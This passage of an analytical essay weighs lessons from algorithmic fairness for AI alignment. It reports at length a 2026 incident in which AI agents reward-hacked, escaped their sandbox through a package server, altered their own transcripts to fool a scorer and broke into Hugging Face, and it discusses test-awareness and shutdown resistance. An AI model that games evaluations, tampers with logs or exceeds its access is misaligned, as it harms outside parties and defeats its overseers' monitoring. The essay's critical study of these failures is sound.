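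Großmann's other main example is a feedback loop in predictive policing. Two districts have the same amount of crime, but the only patrol is sent each day to whichever has more crimes on record. If the records start at 11 and 10, and the patrol records five crimes a day wherever it goes, the totals after ten days are 61 and 10, so the first district wrongly appears far more dangerous. LaCroix would call this a failure of alignment, whereas Großmann uses it to show why alignment is not enough. Which of them is right depends on whether "alignment" covers a system's effects on its surroundings. A broader definition takes in more of the possible harms but makes alignment harder to achieve.

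Großmann wants developers and institutions to monitor AI's effects on society continuously, hold the people who deploy agents responsible, and prepare to recover from damage. He warns that waiting for a solution to alignment would delay such measures. As an example of people who expect a final solution, he quotes MIRI's call to stop AI development until someone solves the problem. But stopping development is a political measure too, and a more drastic one than any of his. People can believe that alignment has a solution without becoming complacent about institutions. Großmann still calls alignment an important form of risk control and says research on it offers useful insight into how models fail.

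### Replies from alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers accept much of the sociotechnical critique. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger said that safety is "not purely a technical problem". Keeping a human in the loop is expensive, and no single company has enough reason to pay for it, because the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is shared by everyone. Alignment alone does not change those incentives. Krueger and Victoria Krakovna, another alignment researcher, also co-wrote *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from other fields. It finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes the different camps want and proposes research on AI as part of larger social systems.

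Another reply is that the critics have a different problem in mind. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that safety researchers tend to define their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which conflicts with the simple view that any project to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Someone with the narrower goal can agree that chatbots spread stereotypes but consider that a separate problem. Großmann answers that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes in a complex society may have large effects. This is a good reason to watch for other dangers while continuing to work on a known one.

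In a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue that "alignment" covers at least three ideals, and that work towards one can set back another.

| Ideal | What has to be aligned | With what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a fact |
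| Social judiciousness | Systems in actual use | An external moral standard | A recommender keeps users clicking but polarises them |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system optimises for | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system hides its aims until people can no longer stop it |

Reducing false statements serves the first two ideals, since a more accurate chatbot spreads less misinformation. But a model with a better grasp of the facts may also understand its own situation better, which could help it deceive its overseers. Similarly, training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive may teach it to hide its intentions.

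The sociotechnical critique about whose values should count applies most strongly to social judiciousness, where people disagree about the standard itself. It applies less to takeover avoidance because, as Jha and colleagues observe, almost nobody wants an AI takeover. People mostly disagree about how likely a takeover is, which is a question of fact. Lazar and Nelson's concern about power remains, however, because preventing an AI takeover does not settle which people should control AI.

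Jha and colleagues consider the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of performance, but they have found no published argument that the ideals are broadly compatible. They do not measure how often conflicts occur, so their examples show that the ideals can conflict, but not that they often do. They argue that researchers need clear concepts before they can collect useful data, and suggest testing whether methods that reduce false statements also strengthen the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers.

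The ambiguity already matters for regulation. According to Jha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between the ideals. An auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias when the worry was that it might copy itself to other computers, or the reverse.

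## Does the fairness history carry over to alignment?

Alignment researchers could draw at least three lessons from the history of algorithmic fairness. One is that they might save time by studying institutions now, since fairness researchers began with formal definitions, found their limits, and went on to study courts, lenders and employers. A harsher lesson is that formal definitions of values fail, and that proofs about idealised agents will fail in the same way. The opposite lesson is that a field can give up its formal tools too soon. Researchers on educational testing largely stopped working on definitions of fairness after 1976, and forty years later computer scientists had to prove much the same conflict again.

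These lessons imply different ways to spend money on alignment. The precedent suggests hiring people to study how AI companies run their tests and who has the authority to stop one. If formal definitions are bound to fail, the money for proofs about agents should go elsewhere. But mathematicians should stay and work on better questions if the danger is giving up too soon.

Narayanan combines the precedent with the warning against giving up. He suggests a "third wave" of fairness research that addresses institutions and politics but keeps the technical detail that earlier critics neglected. The textbook he co-wrote still uses fairness metrics, but as diagnostics that can reveal a discriminatory system and never as constraints to satisfy.

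### Are the values contested?

The case for moving alignment research from formal models to institutions needs four premises:

1. Both fields turn contested values into formulas.
2. In both fields, the formulas leave out the context that decides what happens to people.
3. In both fields, limit theorems show that the formal project is misdirected.
4. Institutions can do what the formulas could not.

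Großmann supports the claim about contested values with an example from language processing. Programs often represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. In 2016 Bolukbasi and co-authors edited such lists to remove the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keep the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to judge which links are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning, even though the edit looks obvious. If researchers need value judgements to correct single words, they will also need them to specify how a general-purpose assistant should behave.

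Some alignment goals are much less contested than the choice of a fairness metric. Two people could agree on every fact about COMPAS and still disagree about which error rate matters, but it is harder to imagine informed people disagreeing about whether an AI agent should lie to its supervisors or break into another company's servers to pass a test. Nayebi's proposal to align AI with a few safety objectives, such as keeping the off switch usable, relies on this kind of agreement.

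The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 fail even Großmann's strict test, which measures a system only against a target fixed in advance. The agents had been instructed to use one specified software flaw and told that any other approach would fail.

People agree less on the details. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI says that it sometimes wants agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate ingenuity from cheating in training. Someone also has to decide who counts as an overseer, and what an agent should do if an overseer gives it a criminal order. So the premise is true of much of what people call alignment, but mostly false of a small core that includes accepting shutdown and not deceiving overseers.

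### Does the context decide the outcome?

A COMPAS score has an effect only when somebody acts on it, and Kentucky's judges often ignored their risk scores. The setting also matters for AI agents. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the computers around it during the same hacking exercises. Running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

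The company measured this itself, and it varied the software setting, not the social one, but the result is good evidence that the same model can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. A better setting reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. If the original rate were one run in ten, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten attempts in every 10,000 runs, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July.

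The objection to this premise is that some dangers come with the system wherever it is deployed. OpenAI describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet during training in May 2026. The task referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent could not open because it had no internet access, so it attacked one of the few services it could reach, a server that supplied software packages. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a test website. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the timestamp that way.

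Neither task was a hacking exercise. An agent with this tendency would bring it to a hospital or a bank, and each institution would have to defend itself. The damage would depend on those defences, so critics are right that a model of the agent alone cannot predict the harm. But explaining why the agent kept attacking would still require studying the agent as well as the institution.

### Do the limit theorems show that the project is misdirected?

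The theorems in both fields show that no method can meet certain demands in every case, but this does not mean researchers should stop trying to meet them in particular cases. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Engineers still check individual programs, and they write programs that are easier to check.

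Limit theorems also restrict the alternatives to formal work. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that finitely many observations cannot generally certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of inputs. This is a problem for regulators who rely on testing as well as for theorists who want guarantees.

Researchers can also use a theorem to choose their goals. Courts and lenders learned from the fairness theorems which criteria they would have to choose between. Dai and Xiao cite research by Liu and co-authors that goes further, arguing that impossibility results often come from implicit assumptions about how the data arise. If so, each assumption is something that someone might change. In alignment, Nayebi's lower bounds led him to drop "all human values" as a target and look for a shorter list of values.

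Formal work can start from the consequences that critics accuse it of ignoring. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for example, let a planner limit how much harm a system may do to any person or group. They then derive a training method from that limit.

A weaker version of the premise is right. Mathematicians cannot solve the problem alone, because someone has to decide which demand to relax. The history of algorithmic fairness gives little support to a stronger version, since the theorems were probably not the main reason institutions got more attention.

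### Can institutions see what a system is doing?

Courts and regulators have done things that no fairness formula could, such as ordering Rite Aid to stop using facial recognition, but they can act only on what they know. ProPublica's reporters could calculate COMPAS's error rates from public records without the vendor's help, whereas it was much harder to find out what OpenAI's agents had done.

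Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even at an average of only a million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

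The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also powered about 5% of the attackers. The assistants made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific case of an assistant lying, but could not rule it out.

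OpenAI also controlled the investigation's scope. It set the dates, and the agreed questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards worked and how well the company had responded. It could also remove non-public information before publication. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. It acknowledges that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

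METR had called for much deeper access before it agreed to these terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. A law could require companies to grant that access but could not make the AI assistants reliable, so institutions that oversee capable AI will depend on technical research into how to read and check what AI systems do.

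### A test that its subject can defeat

People often game a risk score. Narayanan cites research on officials who altered the inputs to a decision system to get the result they considered just, and a defendant may answer a questionnaire dishonestly. But the score itself doesn't influence an audit, so an auditor who collects more cases gets a better estimate of the error rate.

This may not be true of an AI agent. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 test runs. If it behaves the same way outside the test, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.03% of runs. If it can tell when someone is testing it, the 10,000 runs show only how it behaves in tests, and another million would not change that. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and co-authors that points to this problem. They trained models on texts that described evaluation procedures, and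 the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

Some of OpenAI's agents went further and tried to change the evidence. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and that about 7% altered parts of them. They had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. The alterations METR found were small trials of this technique. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and there was little sign that they planned to fool people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. But METR found altered output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

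Theory is more valuable in alignment than it was in fairness because an AI system might cheat. In 2015, Soares and colleagues analysed an agent with a reason to manipulate its programmers. No system could do so at the time, but the analysis gave later researchers a reason to question whether good behaviour in a test was genuine.

Fairness researchers could also study deployed systems, such as COMPAS, and records of outcomes almost from the start. In 2021 Andrus and colleagues contrasted fairness research on existing models and imperfect data with AI safety's concern for the long term. That contrast is now partly out of date, since OpenAI has searched millions of training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour. But nobody has data on an AI takeover, and it would make no sense to wait for some. So alignment researchers have to rely more on theory for the outcomes that worry them most, and they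 have fewer chances to discover that the theory is wrong.

### A hiring screen and an agent that resists shutdown

Narayanan describes hiring tools that score applicants on games, such as one that measures how long a person waits before popping a virtual balloon. He has called such tools elaborate random number generators. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants would do the job well, and the game in effect picks 300 people at random. It selects men and women at the same rate, so it passes a demographic parity audit. It also satisfies equalized odds on average, since every applicant has the same 30% chance whatever their sex or ability. Yet only about 90 of the 300 selected would do the job well, the same proportion as in the applicant pool.

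This case fits the precedent well, because fairness criteria cannot explain what is wrong with the hiring tool, but a study of employers might. Narayanan suggests that many employers do not care whether the tool works, because their old interviews did not predict performance well either. The software is cheap, helps with their legal defence and spares them from admitting that they do not know how to choose candidates.

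However, this example is weak evidence that formal tools fail. The gaming is detectable with a simple calculation, since 30% of the people selected are good workers, the same share as among all applicants. The employer was measuring the wrong thing. To make the right measurement, an outsider would need access to the tool and to later performance records, and getting that access takes institutional power.

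An agent that resists shutdown is a different case because the motive comes from the agent's goal, which it can usually achieve more of while it is running. Even if a company wrote excellent rules about when to switch the agent off, the agent would still gain by hiding a fault that would make someone apply them, and studying the company would not reveal this motive.

Such a study would help with the later problem of whether anyone uses the switch. An engineer who sees a worrying sign may hesitate to stop a run that the company has spent a week on. Safety then depends on the engineer's judgement, even if the agent is perfectly obedient.

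The corrigibility case best supports the warning against giving up formal tools. The theorists never fully defined a corrigible agent, but their failed attempts showed which incentives to look for. The theory cannot predict how often a trained language model will resist correction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the exercises on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the exercises, and some may be impossible.

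OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they could all reach the server that supplied software packages. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Within hours they had found a way to calculate the flags without hacking the programs, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI was not running such a check.

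The agents spent the next days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined. They found Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed online, and on July 11 hundreds of agents attacked the company, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part in total. They got into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agent theory explains much of this as reward hacking. The score was meant to measure hacking skill, but the agents pursued the score itself. Training had sometimes rewarded them for doing the same. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and earned the reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

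The theory also helps explain why agents collected passwords and access they had no immediate use for, since these are useful for almost any goal. METR had AI assistants label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The assistants labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 as having a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, but the investigators did not check these labels closely.

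The theory did not predict how generous the agents would be to each other. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, which is the reverse of resisting shutdown. One wrote in its reasoning that its prospects were already near zero, so the sacrifice was rational. This makes sense if an agent values the others' success as much as its own. If it has a 2% chance of passing, but an experiment has a 1% chance of helping 300 others to pass, the experiment would produce three passes on average, compared with 0.02 for carrying on. But a theorist could explain almost any behaviour by choosing the goal after seeing it.

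Training is a more specific explanation. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. It found that some agents had also learned to use improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced this.

The agents also had some odd scruples. One proposed using a system they had already hacked to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, and another vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person. METR's search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of them did.

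OpenAI had chances to stop the agents sooner. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second chance on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents using a message board and decided the evaluation could continue. On July 4, the agents' traffic brought down the package server. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, but its incident response leaders did not yet understand the message board's significance. The company next noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

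Both explanations are correct, and they lead to different remedies. If staff had stopped the evaluation on June 27 until they understood the message board, the attack would probably not have happened, but the agents would have kept the tendencies they had learned. The attack would also not have happened if the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible, but the network would still have been weak and the response to the next intruder just as slow.

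Commentators have tended to pick one side. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* concludes that the incident was essentially a failure of safeguards, not a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot". These views are compatible, since a failure of safeguards can reveal what the safeguards had been preventing. OpenAI's description of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" is harder to accept, because the company found in its own review that the cheating had been growing in training and that agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

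The case supports the fairness precedent, since explaining the attack requires studying how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. It also supports keeping technical tools, because only the transcripts and training data show where the agents' behaviour came from. It gives the least support to the lesson that formal definitions fail, because OpenAI was relying on network controls and monitoring to contain its agents, not on a theorem about them.

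### When proofs become cheap

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Fairness researchers and agent theorists did their early work when a proof could take experts months, so neither history shows what happens when proofs take little work. Claims about the consequences for alignment are therefore mostly inferences.

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people care about. An AI system could correctly prove that a risk score satisfies equalized odds, and the score could still treat groups unequally because the outcome in the theorem is arrest, not crime. Großmann makes a related point about Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and co-authors to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Its guarantees depend on the chosen specification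 and the accuracy of the model.

Proofs that are easy to produce would probably help most where people already agree on a precise requirement. In June 2026, agents got administrator rights on OpenAI's package server by sending it a forged token with an invalid signature, and the server returned a valid token. Nobody would dispute the clear requirement that the server never grant administrator rights in exchange for an invalid signature. An AI system might have proved that the server's actual code met this requirement, or found the flaw by failing to prove it.

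The July attack shows how easily someone could prove the wrong statement. On July 9 OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet, but the agent then got out through another weakness in the package server. A proof that the controls blocked direct connections could have been valid but useless, because the hard part was realising that the package server was also a way out.

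Faster proofs could also improve the definitions themselves. A theorist who has spent a year proving something about one definition of corrigibility has a strong reason to defend it. If proofs take an hour, they could try ten definitions in a week and ask an AI system to find a case that each one handles badly, like the agent that builds an arm to press its own shutdown button. People would spend less time proving and more time judging whether a counterexample matters. This is a new reason to keep formal tools, since they now take less work to use and are still as good at exposing a bad definition.

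However, no amount of computing power will overturn a correct proof that something is impossible. Nobody has a formula for "deceives its overseers" that would apply to a neural network's behaviour in every conversation. Proofs that are easy to produce will probably help less the more a goal depends on meaning and intention.

Companies may also misuse proofs as some hiring firms have misused bias audits. A vendor could check a tool against 20 fairness criteria, find that it satisfies six, and advertise machine-checked proofs of those six. Each proof would be correct, and customers might trust them more than an ordinary audit. An AI developer could do the same with safety properties that are easy to prove but have little to do with the main danger.

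METR's investigators could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts, but regulators would have to check only a theorem and its definitions. The theorem may fit on a page even if its proof runs to millions of lines. If an AI system also writes the theorem and definitions, it could leave out an inconvenient case without making a logical mistake. A regulator who accepts such proofs would therefore need people who know the hospital, court or computer network in question to read the theorem and look for what it omits.
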